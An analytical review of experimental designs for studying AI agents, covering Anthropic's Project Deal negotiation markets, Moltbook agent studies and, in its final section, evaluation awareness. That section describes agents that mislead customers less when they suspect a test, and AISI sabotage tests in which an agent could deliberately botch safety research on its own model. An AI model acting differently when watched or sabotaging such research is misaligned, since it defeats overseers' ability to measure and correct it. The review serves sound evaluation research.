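Anthropic concludes that participants with Haiku did not notice their disadvantage. In the survey, participants ranked their results in all four markets from best to worst, without being told which models had produced them. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher.

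A split of 17 out of 28 (61%) could easily arise by chance (p = 0.345), but the 95% interval is roughly 42% to 76%, so the result is also compatible with a clear preference for Opus. The survey didn't show that people noticed, but it doesn't rule that out.

The fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so an average near 4 may mean that most deals seemed fair, or that deals seemed unfair in both directions and the ratings averaged out. A few dollars may also matter little to someone selling an item they wanted to get rid of, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would overlook a weaker agent when selling a car.

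Instructions to bargain hard had no clear effect either. Claude read the interviews and identified the participants who had asked for aggressive negotiation. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell (5.2 percentage points, p = 0.43). The items that sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, the gap was about $1 and not statistically significant (p = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants chose their own negotiating style, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on the two models.

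### What the four markets leave open

Giving everyone Opus probably wouldn't make everyone better off on price, because every extra dollar for a seller comes from a buyer. In the regression, an Opus seller raises the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45. If the two effects simply add up, prices in an all-Opus market would be only $0.23 higher than in an all-Haiku market. The price advantage, like the 40-point gap in the market with 60 buyers, exists only while some people have a weaker agent.

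The number of deals is different, because the total can grow and a deal that both parties want can benefit both. Opus may have found trades that Haiku would have missed. It may also have taken trades that the Haiku agents would otherwise have made, and the estimate of 2.07 doesn't separate these two effects.

The experiment observed *Y*(1, 1) in markets A and D, and both *Y*(1, 0.5) and *Y*(0, 0.5) in markets B and C. It never observed *Y*(0, 0), which would have required an all-Haiku market. Without that market, the experiment can't measure the total effect or show whether people with Haiku did badly because Haiku is a poor negotiator or because it had to face Opus. Adding one would probably have cost little, since goods changed hands in only one of the four markets.

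Testing whether the mix of agents affected the number of deals would also have taken more markets of each kind. If the mix made no difference, both all-Opus markets would still have more deals than both mixed ones one time in six by chance, because there are six ways to choose two markets out of four. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least four markets of each kind, which gives 70 possible arrangements, and the two most extreme have a combined probability of 2.9%.

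Results from only a few markets can be misleading, as one simulation shows. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulates a car-rental market in which language models play 200 renters and six sellers. Half the renters received an assistant that could cancel an unwanted add-on, while a panel of one renter in ten never got one. In the first ten markets, the assistants appeared to harm this panel, whose spending rose by $1.71 a day (±1.61). In twenty more markets, the panel's spending fell by $0.28 (±1.14), and over all thirty it rose by $0.38 (±0.94), which is consistent with no harm.

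Huang and Xiao also ran copies of each market in which the sellers could not change their prices or fees. In those copies, the assistants saved their users $13.7 a day. When sellers could respond, which they did mainly by raising the daily rate, the saving fell to $8.7. A one-week experiment among colleagues could hardly capture this kind of adjustment. The dollar amounts should not be applied to real customers, because the simulated renters opened the fine print on 82.5% of days, while at most 1% of human shoppers did so in the field data that the paper cites.

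The choice of participants further limits Project Deal's external validity. They were volunteers from an AI company trading with people they knew, and one asked his agent to be nice because the others were his coworkers. The company gave each of them $100 in real money, paid as a gift card after adjusting for what their agent had bought and sold. Participants also couldn't reject a deal. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and he might have refused it if he could, as the bike's owner might have refused the $38 offer. Anthropic stresses that it does not recommend deploying agents this way. The gap between strong and weak models could be smaller if owners normally approve each deal.

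### Assigning whole clusters

If strong and weak agents compete for the same buyers, the tester can put them in separate markets. Suppose the operator runs 20 markets like the one above, giving every seller the strong agent in ten of them and the weak agent in the other ten. Each market sells 60 items, so the comparison correctly gives an effect of zero.

The price is precision, as it was when Alibaba assigned whole workers instead of chats. With *m* sellers per market and a correlation of *ρ* between the results of two sellers in the same market, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

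1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With 100 sellers per market and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so 2,000 sellers provide about as much information as 336 independent ones.

Real markets are also rarely separate. Su and Yan (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, describe this problem at LinkedIn, in tests of ordinary recommendation software rather than AI agents. To learn how a new feed algorithm affects people who write posts, LinkedIn has to change the feed of the people who read them. It randomly assigns each writer to the new or the old algorithm, then gives each reader the version assigned to the writers they interact with most. Many readers follow writers in both groups, so about 30% of the interaction between writers and readers crossed from one group to the other.

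Suppose the effect on a writer is proportional to the share of their audience with the new algorithm. Writers in the new condition have it for 70% of their audience, and writers in the old condition have it for 30%. The difference is 40 percentage points instead of 100, so the test measures only 40% of the full effect.

Removing every writer with more than 20% leakage cut the sample from 2.2 million writers to 339,000 but lowered overall leakage only from 30.03% to 28.73%, because the readers of the removed writers still interacted with the writers who remained. Su and Yan got leakage below 10% by removing about a tenth of the writers at a time and reassigning the readers after each round. Grouping writers by shared audience before assignment cut the remaining leakage by another 56%.

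Some bias remains even then, and the writers left in the test are not typical of the platform, because the procedure starts by excluding those with the largest networks. Su and Yan therefore correct the estimate for the remaining leakage and reweight it to represent all writers. Both steps require knowing who interacts with whom. This could be harder for AI agents, because an agent that searches every shop on the web would cross almost any boundary a tester could draw.

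### Varying the share of treated units

Assigning whole clusters gives the total effect but not what happens at partial adoption. A randomised saturation design provides both. The tester first randomly assigns each market a share of strong agents, and then randomly picks which sellers in that market get them. If strong agents are always twice as likely to make a sale as weak ones, the markets with 60 buyers would give these results:

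| Share with strong agents | Strong agents' sale rate | Weak agents' sale rate | Items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60% | 60 |
| 25% | 96% | 48% | 60 |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 60 |
| 75% | 69% | 34% | 60 |
| 100% | 60% | – | 60 |

At every share in between, the strong agent looks far better than the weak one. Its extra sales come from the weak agents, whose sale rate declines, and the last column shows that the market as a whole gains nothing.

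Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to test a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers find work. They randomly set the share of job seekers assigned to the programme in each of 235 local labour markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then picked those job seekers at random. After eight months, those assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But they found that the gains did not last and came partly at the expense of job seekers outside the programme, especially where jobs were scarce. They concluded that the net benefit was very small. An ordinary experiment with one treated and one untreated group would have made the programme look like a success.

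The analysis assumes that a unit's result may depend on its own treatment and on how many others in its cluster are treated, but not on which others are treated or on anything in other clusters (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026, *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*). In an agent market, which others are treated may matter a great deal. If you are selling a bike, one strong agent selling an identical bike affects you more than ten agents selling books.

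Liu and colleagues also explain why testing for spillover requires a modified randomisation test. Under the hypothesis of no spillover, a seller with a weak agent would do equally well whether 20% or 60% of the market had strong agents. A standard randomisation test would redraw the whole assignment, but a redraw can give this seller a strong agent, and the hypothesis does not determine how the seller would do then. Their test therefore uses only units that remained untreated and swaps the treated shares between whole clusters. It is valid even with few clusters. In simulations based on a cash-transfer experiment in Malawi, which had few areas at each share, conventional regression could produce too many false positives.

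An analysis of the direct effect should account for any earlier check for spillover, even one that found none. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) treats the check and the analysis as a two-stage procedure, in which the second test has to allow for being run only because of the first result. A study, particularly a small one, can also fail to detect spillover that exists.

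### Switching a whole market back and forth

Often there is only one market. The tester can then run a switchback experiment, which gives every seller the strong agent in some randomly chosen periods and the weak agent in the others, so that strong and weak agents never compete for the same buyers at the same time. According to *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026), the method goes back to agricultural experiments of the 1930s and 1940s.

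What one period does to the next now becomes the main problem. Suppose that each week the strong agents persuade ten of next week's buyers to buy early. Weekly sales then depend on the previous week as well:

| | After a strong week | After a weak week |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agents this week | 60 | 70 |
| Weak agents this week | 50 | 60 |

Strong agents bring forward ten sales from the following week. If the market has strong agents every week, it sells 60 items a week, because each week gains ten sales from the next and loses ten to the one before. It also sells 60 with weak agents every week, so the true effect is zero. But if a coin toss decides which agents run each week, strong weeks average 65 sales and weak weeks 55, an apparent gain of ten. Strict alternation raises the apparent gain to 20, with 70 sales in strong weeks and 50 in weak ones. This persistence of earlier conditions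 is called carryover.

If carryover lasts only one week, the tester can discard every week whose condition differs from the week before. The remaining weeks all have 60 sales, and the estimate is right. With weekly coin tosses, this discards about half the data. Tossing the coin every four weeks discards less but leaves only six independent assignments in 24 weeks.

Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing platform that tests a higher fare on 20,000 requests in 20 blocks of 1,000. The experiment has only 20 independent assignments. Their method groups neighbouring blocks into sections before the experiment and keeps only the sections that had the same condition throughout. It then removes the first *m* periods of each remaining section, where *m* is the number of periods the tester assumes carryover lasts.

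The choice of *m* is partly a guess, though data can rule out some values. Liu and Zhong test the shortest duration first, then longer ones, and stop at the first one the data do not rule out. This gives only a minimum for how long carryover lasts. They also test for anticipation, in which people respond to a change before it happens. For example, a rider might refuse a fare because the platform has announced a lower one for later.

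AI agents have memory, which adds a source of carryover that fares don't have. If a strong agent keeps notes on customers and past negotiations, the weak agent may inherit them when the market switches to it. The tester can give each model its own memory, but then each one returns with notes a period out of date, and the tester still can't reset the buyers' memories.

Researchers are also trying to combine switching treatments over time with assigning them across several markets. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) assumes an upper limit on carryover and describes two online trials. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) rebalances the groups in each period using earlier results, but leaves unlimited carryover and spillover between markets to future work.

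Jia, Frazier and colleagues (2025), in *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference*, allow the pattern of contact between units to change during the experiment, as when drivers move around a city. They assign conditions to blocks of units for blocks of time, and show that the error shrinks as the number of blocks grows, but more slowly when the units are more connected. Their proof requires that contacts change independently of the treatment, which is doubtful for trading agents. In Project Deal, the Opus agents made more deals, so the treatment changed who dealt with whom.

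### When nobody knows which accounts are human

All these designs assume that the tester knows what the units are. A social platform may have both human and AI accounts, and its operator may want to know how a change affects the people. On Moltbook, a social network intended for AI agents, the operator may instead want to know how a change affects the agents, though some accounts may belong to people. Classifying every account as human or AI would introduce errors into every group.

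Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, propose a method that needs only a probability that each account is human, for example from a classifier. Averaged over a large group, these probabilities give the expected share of humans. Suppose a change to the platform raises average daily use by 5 minutes in a group that is 80% human and by 3 minutes in a group that is 40% human. Leaving aside effects between accounts, with *h* for the effect on humans and *a* for the effect on AI agents,

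0.8*h* + 0.2*a* = 5 and 0.4*h* + 0.6*a* = 3,

so *h* = 6 and *a* = 1, without anyone having identified a single account.

The full method also allows for accounts influencing each other. In its model, a group's average depends on the group's share of humans, the share of the group that received the change, the share of the whole platform that received it, and the platform's average in the previous period. Overman and colleagues fit this model to many groups that differ in composition and exposure, then use it to predict how humans would behave if every account received the change and if none did.

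The method does not require knowing who interacts with whom, but it does require strong assumptions. Each account must have only a small influence, which rules out celebrities and groups of coordinated bots run by one operator, and the change being studied must not alter which accounts are human. The researchers have so far tried the method only on a simulated platform where language models played both the humans and the AI agents.

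The probabilities also have to be right on average. If the first group in the example were 60% human because the classifier had misclassified some bots as human, the correct answer would be *h* = 9 and *a* = −1. The method would have understated the effect on people by a third and failed to show that the change reduced the bots' activity.

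## How much of an agent's behaviour comes from its instructions, schedule and operators?

Even when an account on Moltbook certainly runs on a language model, the model may have picked a post's topic itself, an instruction file may have suggested it, or the owner may have requested it just before. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers the network's first 61 days, acknowledges that it cannot distinguish these cases. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) likewise treats a human's role in running an agent as private information.

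Three studies have tried to separate these sources of behaviour. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) deployed thirteen agents and varied their files. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) looked for signs of human prompting in the timing of posts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared activity before and after the platform changed its instructions.

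### How an agent comes to post

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works like the discussion site Reddit, with topic communities, comments and votes. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on the owner's machine and connects a language model to tools. The owner's files contain instructions for the model's behaviour. SOUL.md describes a personality, and AGENTS.md contains operating rules and instructions for using memory.

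A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals to download a checklist, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and work through it. The agent looks at the feed, may comment or write a post, and then stops until the next waking. Another file from Moltbook, skill.md, explains what agents can do on the site, and a later one, rules.md, sets limits.

All of this is part of the agent scaffold, but Moltbook controls the checklist. When the company edits it, agents across the network receive new instructions, whatever their owners intended. To hold the scaffold constant, a tester has to replace Moltbook's checklist with a fixed one.

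### Thirteen agents, one per condition

Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University used a checklist to instruct every agent to answer comments on its own posts, read the 25 newest posts, comment on three, upvote and follow as it saw fit, and write a post if it had something to say. A timer activated each agent every 20 minutes for a week, which produced about 400 sessions per agent.

The control agent had OpenClaw's default files and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents had a different personality file, four had a different model, and four had extra operating rules that set high or low autonomy, with or without memory. An utterance is a post or a comment. The contradiction rate is the number of phrases such as "however", "but" or "I disagree" per 100 sentences.

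| Agent | What differed from the control | Words per utterance | Contradiction rate | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 91.93 | 10.84 | 8 |
| Oracle | Personality: terse, cryptic | 9.30 | 3.20 | 5 |
| Explainer | Personality: thorough, warm | 261.47 | 10.59 | 9 |
| Contrarian | Personality: argumentative | 122.10 | 32.70 | 7 |
| Mirror | Personality: adapts to others | 84.25 | 7.65 | 4 |
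| Opus 4.7 | Model | 215.87 | 16.32 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 190.85 | 20.21 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 95.60 | 15.37 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144.48 | 13.62 | 6 |
| Maverick | Rules: high autonomy, memory | 88.99 | 6.25 | 8 |
| Drifter | Rules: high autonomy, no memory | 66.24 | 5.75 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Rules: low autonomy, memory | 84.50 | 4.84 | 4 |
| Ghost | Rules: low autonomy, no memory | 93.15 | 6.99 | 11 |

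The paper concludes that personality is the strongest influence, because utterance length ranged from 9.30 to 261.47 words across the four personalities. But the personality files specified these differences fairly directly. Oracle was instructed to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph and never to ask questions, and it asked none. Explainer was instructed to unpack every idea fully. The agents therefore followed style instructions for a week among strangers, which was not guaranteed. It is a separate and more interesting question whether a personality file also changes behaviour it doesn't mention, such as how readily an agent reveals its owner's data.

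The ranking of the three influences also depends on how extreme the researchers made each version. A rule limiting every reply to ten words would probably have made operating rules look as powerful as personality. The two low-autonomy agents had a milder rule, to prefer short responses, and Ghost still wrote slightly more than the control.

With one agent per condition, the study can't separate the effect of a condition from the peculiarities of one agent. Suppose the length of utterance *s* by agent *i* is

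length(*i*, *s*) = *c* + *a*(*i*) + *e*(*i*, *s*),

where *c* is the average for the condition, *a*(*i*) is a lasting difference between this agent and others with the same files, and *e*(*i*, *s*) varies from one utterance to the next. Two identical agents could drift apart because one happens to start in a philosophy community, receives long replies and keeps those conversations in its context. Averaging over 400 sessions removes almost all of *e*(*i*, *s*) but none of *a*(*i*).

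To see how much this matters, suppose that identically configured agents vary with a standard deviation of 20 words, that one agent's utterances vary with a standard deviation of 60, and that each agent writes one utterance per session. These numbers are invented. Treating all 400 sessions as independent gives a standard error of about 4 words for the difference between two agents. Including the variation between agents raises it to about 29. Drifter's utterances were 26 words shorter than the control's, which is six standard errors by the first calculation but less than one by the second. The 252-word gap between Explainer and Oracle is almost nine standard errors even by the second.

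The largest contrasts are probably real, but many of the smaller ones could be due to chance variation in a single agent's week. The study can't provide an estimate to replace the invented figure of 20, because estimating it requires at least two agents with the same configuration. A randomisation test would need at least four agents per condition, the same minimum as for whole markets.

Agents with memory did not consistently visit fewer communities than agents without it, so Ghost's 11 communities are weak evidence of what memory does. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory, like Ghost, forms no habitual attachment to a community, and they point to Sentinel, which had the same rules plus memory and visited only four. But among the high-autonomy agents, Maverick, which had memory, visited eight communities and Drifter, which did not, visited five. The agents without memory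 may also have kept some earlier context. OpenClaw kept one session open for each agent across wakings, so erasing the memory files did not necessarily remove earlier conversations from the model's input.

### A different prompt for the control

The message that woke the agents also differed between parts of the experiment, a flaw that even a hundred agents per condition would not have fixed. The control and personality agents were told to engage "per your SOUL.md personality". The agents with other models were told only to "engage with the platform", and those with extra rules were told to follow their operational rules.

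The control is therefore a clean comparison only for the personality agents. All four alternative models had higher contradiction rates than the control and asked fewer questions, which the paper attributes to the models. But these agents differed from the control in both model and prompt, so either could be responsible. The four models shared a prompt, so comparisons among them avoid this problem. For example, Opus 4.7 wrote more than twice as many words per utterance as GPT 5.4, though again there was only one agent per model.

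Similarly, all four agents with extra rules had lower contradiction rates than the control, even Maverick and Drifter, whose rules told them to express opinions and take positions. It would be odd for opposite rules to have the same effect, and a prompt that all four shared but the control lacked explains the result at least as well as the rules do. Running three default agents, one with each wake-up prompt, would have shown how much the wording mattered.

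Several smaller problems also make the results harder to interpret. The team restarted some sessions by hand, occasionally at a different frequency. Posts stayed hidden if an agent failed the arithmetic puzzle Moltbook sets for new content. Some of the study's agents also met each other on the site, so their results were not fully independent. The paper reproduces a conversation between its Sonnet and GPT agents.

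### Posting rhythm as a sign of human prompting

Li had no control over any agent and tried to infer from public data which ones had a human behind their posts. Li reasoned that an agent that wakes on a timer should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post irregularly. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Four intervals of 4 hours give a coefficient of 0. Intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a coefficient of 1.3.

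The data cover 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over the platform's first fourteen days, up to 10 February 2026. Li classed agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous group, 54.8% in the human-influenced group and 29.9% in between. The 1,510 agents in the autonomous group make up only 2.7% of all agents in the data.

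The method assumes that automatic agents post regularly, but Moltbook's checklist lets an agent decide whether to post. Suppose an agent wakes at exact intervals and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before. The number of wakings from one post to the next then has mean 1/*p* and standard deviation √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so

coefficient of variation = √(1 − *p*).

The coefficient is below 0.5 only if *p*, the fraction of wakings at which the agent posts, is above 0.75. A fully automatic agent that posts half the times it wakes has a coefficient of 0.71, which puts it in the mixed group. One that posts a tenth of the times it wakes has a coefficient of 0.95, just short of the human-influenced group.

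The "autonomous" agents' median of 11.3 posts a day raises another doubt. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time writes only six posts a day, and posting several times per waking would have made the intervals irregular. These agents were therefore probably running on faster timers, and their regularity may come from simple scripts that publish whatever the owner has prepared. Li acknowledges that an operator could schedule prompts to imitate a heartbeat.

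If irregular timing reveals human influence, it should occur alongside other signs of that influence. Li found no statistically significant association between timing and either promotional or task-like language in the posts (p = 0.20) or the type of X account that owned the agent (p = 0.42). Li interprets this as evidence that the signals capture different aspects of human involvement. The results are also consistent with the timing measure not capturing human involvement at all.

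Counting owners is also hard. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered at the time, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues linked agent profiles to 106,916 X accounts, found that only eight of these owned more than one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But the accounts had a median of zero followers and 98.8% still used the default picture, so one person could easily hold many of them. The number of owners matters for replication because a hundred agents with one operator may all reflect the same person's choices.

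Li applied the timing measure to six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, hostility to humans and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. For each theme, Li found the first post with matching keywords and checked how regularly its author posted. Three of these authors posted irregularly, one had a mixed pattern and two could not be classified from their posting history. Li stresses in the abstract that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only 15.3% of classifiable agents were clearly autonomous, so four picked at random would include none of them about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

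People may still have staged many of the famous posts, because some of the evidence for this doesn't depend on rhythm. Li cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that an unsecured database let anyone post as any agent, and an analysis that traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed. For everyday activity, however, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, doubt that people could have prompted each interaction by hand in a network with more than 19 million comments, though they note that nobody can fully verify the agents' autonomy.

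### A shutdown as a natural experiment

Li had no agents of known status to test the method on, so the test relied mainly on an outage. After the database leak, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and came back on 3 February with every agent's login token reset. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall. Li treats this as independent evidence that the classification works, reasoning that people with an active interest in their agents would reconnect them first.

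This outage did not separate automatic agents from prompted ones, because a person had to log every agent in again. The order in which the agents returned mostly shows how quickly their owners noticed, and a fully automatic agent may have an attentive owner. Outages can still make good natural experiments, since they happen for reasons unrelated to any one agent's behaviour.

The outage could also have produced the irregular rhythms. An agent that posted both before and after the outage has one very long interval in its record. For example, an agent that posts exactly every four hours for fourteen days, except for one gap of 44 hours, has 73 intervals of 4 hours and one of 44. This gives a coefficient of 1.02, so the method classes the agent as human-influenced. Li describes removing intervals shorter than one second but not the outage. If the gap stayed in, it alone would tend to make agents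 that came back quickly look irregular.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which agents returned first after the outage. In one place, it reports that human-influenced agents did. In another, it reports that the share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2% before the outage to 47.9% in the days after, and attributes this to timer-driven agents resuming before people did. The paper treats both findings as support for the classification, but if either result would support it, the outage is a weak test. The findings cover different periods, six hours and about four days, but the explanations still contradict each other.

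The dates of the outage are also uncertain. The methods section puts the start at 17:35 on 31 January, about 68 hours before the restart, but the introduction also gives 1 February, which fits the 44-hour figure. On either date, the site should have been offline for all of 2 February, yet the paper records 101 comments that day from the site's four most prolific commenters. Li writes in an author's note that the study relied extensively on AI tools, went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks, and may still contain errors.

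Comparing each theme's share of posts before and after the outage can't show whether people prompted the content or the instruction files suggested it. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% to 0.06%, which Li takes as a sign that it depended on people. But references to "my human", which the platform's own instructions encouraged, also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%. That drop was steeper than the drops for consciousness claims and cryptocurrency promotion.

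### Six changes to the platform's instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues, most of them at the University of Passau, studied how activity on Moltbook differed before and after the platform deliberately changed its instruction files. They collected 41 archived copies of the three files and found six changes between late January and early March 2026. For each change, they compared activity in the seven days before with the seven days after, though they had only four days of data after the last one.

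| Date | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Waking every half hour instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%; median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds |
| 8 February | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per agent (−88%) |
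| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day (−83%) |
| 25 February | Puzzle before publication; looser advice on following others | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day (+160%); spam share rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with advice against posting out of habit | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day (−48%) |

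These designs have no concurrent control group, so no agents kept the old instructions while others received the new ones. The estimate therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed in the same week, and a great deal was changing. De Marzo and colleagues report that the number of agents active per week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that. Spam floods on 0.8% of posts account for about half of the comments they stored.

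The changes also followed each other so closely that the seven-day windows overlap. The week after 5 February includes the new limits of 8 February, and the week before it includes the restart after the outage. On 5 February, four accounts that Li identified as a bot farm posted about 118,000 comments, then almost stopped. That is nearly 30,000 comments per account, about 300 times the daily limit in the instructions since 31 January. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that an influx of new agents hid the effect of the comment limit, but a simpler explanation is that Moltbook wasn't enforcing it.

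The paper's main evidence that firm limits work is an 88% drop in the average number of posts and comments a new agent made on its first day. From 8 February, a new agent could write at most three posts and 20 comments and join one additional community that day. Almost the entire drop came from comments, which fell from about 29 per new agent to 0.4, while posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57.

A limit of 20 comments doesn't affect an agent that would have written five, so it could lower the average to 0.4 only if about one new agent in 50 had been writing practically all of the comments. That is possible on a site with so much spam, but commenting also collapsed across the whole platform, from a peak of 2.2 million comments in one day between 4 and 6 February, in the week before the limits, to below 10,000 a day around 11 February, in the week after. The number of new agents also rose from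 24,478 to 68,629, so the newcomers may have been of a different kind. The average of 3.57 posts is above the supposed maximum of three, which suggests that the post limit was not fully enforced or that the paper counts the first day differently.

The limits applied only to new agents, so older ones could have served as a comparison. If older agents' commenting fell by a similar percentage over the same days, the limits explain little of the drop.

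Cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83% after the ban on them, but other posts there, which were not banned, also fell by about 79%, from 35,300 to 7,500 a day. The figures for other posts are estimates from the published daily counts and cryptocurrency's share of posts, which fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. The drop in cryptocurrency posts was therefore mostly part of a general decline after a posting surge on 11 and 12 February. Relative to other posts, cryptocurrency posts fell by about 18%. Their share later fell further, to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, so the ban may have worked with a delay.

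Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents respond to hard constraints and ignore soft guidance until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. The March checklist directly tested the second part of this claim. It told agents to make replying to activity on their own posts their first priority, but the share of discussions in which the original author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. It also told agents to upvote what they enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Four days may be too short to judge the effect, especially as the exact date of the change is unknown.

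The paper credits the advice against posting out of habit with halving the number of posts, and groups it with the hard constraints, even though it is only a sentence in a file. If an instruction counts as a hard constraint because it seemed to work, no result could contradict the rule.

Moltbook could run a much better test by randomly assigning agents to receive the old or new version of the checklist, which they download from its server. The groups would still influence each other because agents read each other's posts, but both would experience the same spam floods and the same decline in activity.

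### When the schedule changes halfway through

The change of 5 February also matters for the timing measure, because it falls inside Li's fourteen-day window. Imagine a fully automatic agent that posts at every waking, every 4 hours for the first eight days and every half hour for the last six. This is an illustration, since real agents need not post each time they wake. The agent has 48 intervals of 4 hours and 288 intervals of half an hour, 336 intervals in 336 hours, so the mean is 1 hour. The variance is

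(48 × 4² + 288 × 0.5²) / 336 − 1² = 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

The standard deviation is about 1.22 hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 1.2. The method classes the agent as human-influenced, even though no human has touched it since installation.

Other assumptions give different values for an automatic agent:

| Behaviour of the automatic agent | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| Posts at every waking, before and after the change | 1.2 |
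| Posts at a random half of its wakings | 1.7 |
| Posts at every waking, with a 44-hour outage in the first eight days | 2.6 |
| Posts every 4 hours, then at a random one in eight half-hourly wakings | 0.6 |

The last agent posts about six times a day throughout and falls in the mixed group, so the change does not push every automatic agent over the threshold. Agents installed in January may also have kept their old interval, because OpenClaw stores the instruction to check Moltbook in a file on the owner's machine. Nobody has measured how many agents switched, so the size of the error in the 54.8% figure is unknown.

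Li describes a cycle of four hours or more throughout and does not mention the schedule change. One of the paper's checks reduces the problem by classifying agents within shorter periods. From 7 to 10 February, when the new schedule was already in place, 39.3% of agents counted as autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the full fourteen days. Li attributes part of this difference to longer observation, which reveals irregularities. A schedule change and an outage inside the longer window would have the same effect. However, a short period contains few intervals, which can look regular by chance.

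Zerhoudi and colleagues also calculated coefficients of variation, but drew the opposite conclusion to Li's from high values. Of the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their data, 99 were irregular, with coefficients well above 0.7. Many acted in rapid bursts followed by long pauses, and one performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. The researchers took this as clear evidence of automation, since no person types that fast. Their values are not directly comparable with Li's, because they combine posts and comments while Li used posts alone, but they still show that a script can be highly irregular.

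The thirteen Columbia agents could be used to check the method. A timer woke them every 20 minutes, apart from occasional manual restarts, and Wilson and colleagues recorded when each post and comment appeared. If many of these agents have coefficients above 1.0, irregular timing is not good evidence of human intervention.

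## Do agents behave differently when they take their situation for a test?

An agent can behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, even if its files, model and schedule stay the same. Researchers who study evaluation awareness ask whether an agent can tell a test from real use, whether it says so unprompted, and whether the belief that it is being tested changes what it does. "Belief" here means whatever internal state leads a model to treat its situation as a test.

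A short formula connects the three. Let *s*(test) and *s*(real) be the shares of test cases and real cases that an agent takes for tests. Let *u*(1) be its rate of misconduct in the cases it takes for tests, and *u*(0) its rate in the others. If nothing else differs between the test and real use,

measured rate − real rate = (*s*(test) − *s*(real)) × (*u*(1) − *u*(0)).

Suppose a shop's agent misleads customers in 2% of the chats it takes for tests and in 10% of the others. If it takes 60% of test chats and 5% of real chats for tests, it will mislead customers in 5.2% of test chats and 9.6% of real ones. The two rates would be equal if the agent suspected a test equally often in both kinds of chat, or if suspicion didn't affect its conduct. What the agent says about being tested matters only as evidence of how often it suspects a test.

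### Suspicion from the task or from the environment

A situation can look like a test because of the task or because of the environment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls these task-driven and environment-driven awareness. If a customer asks the clothing shop's agent to forge a receipt, the request is suspicious even in a real chat. If the stock tool returns implausibly convenient data, an ordinary question about a jacket may look staged.

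To separate them, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, collected real sessions in which AISI staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the team reran these tasks in a simulation, where an evaluator model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) played the user and made up the output of the agent's tools. The team also used the simulation for its sabotage tests, in which the agent worked inside an AI company and could deliberately do safety research badly. In some tests, the research would change the agent's own model.

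| | Real environment | Simulated environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding tasks | Real sessions | Same tasks, rerun |
| Opportunities for sabotage | – | Sabotage tests |

The two datasets in the top row have the same tasks, so if a model can tell them apart, it must be recognizing the simulation from the environment. The two in the right-hand column have the same environment but different tasks.

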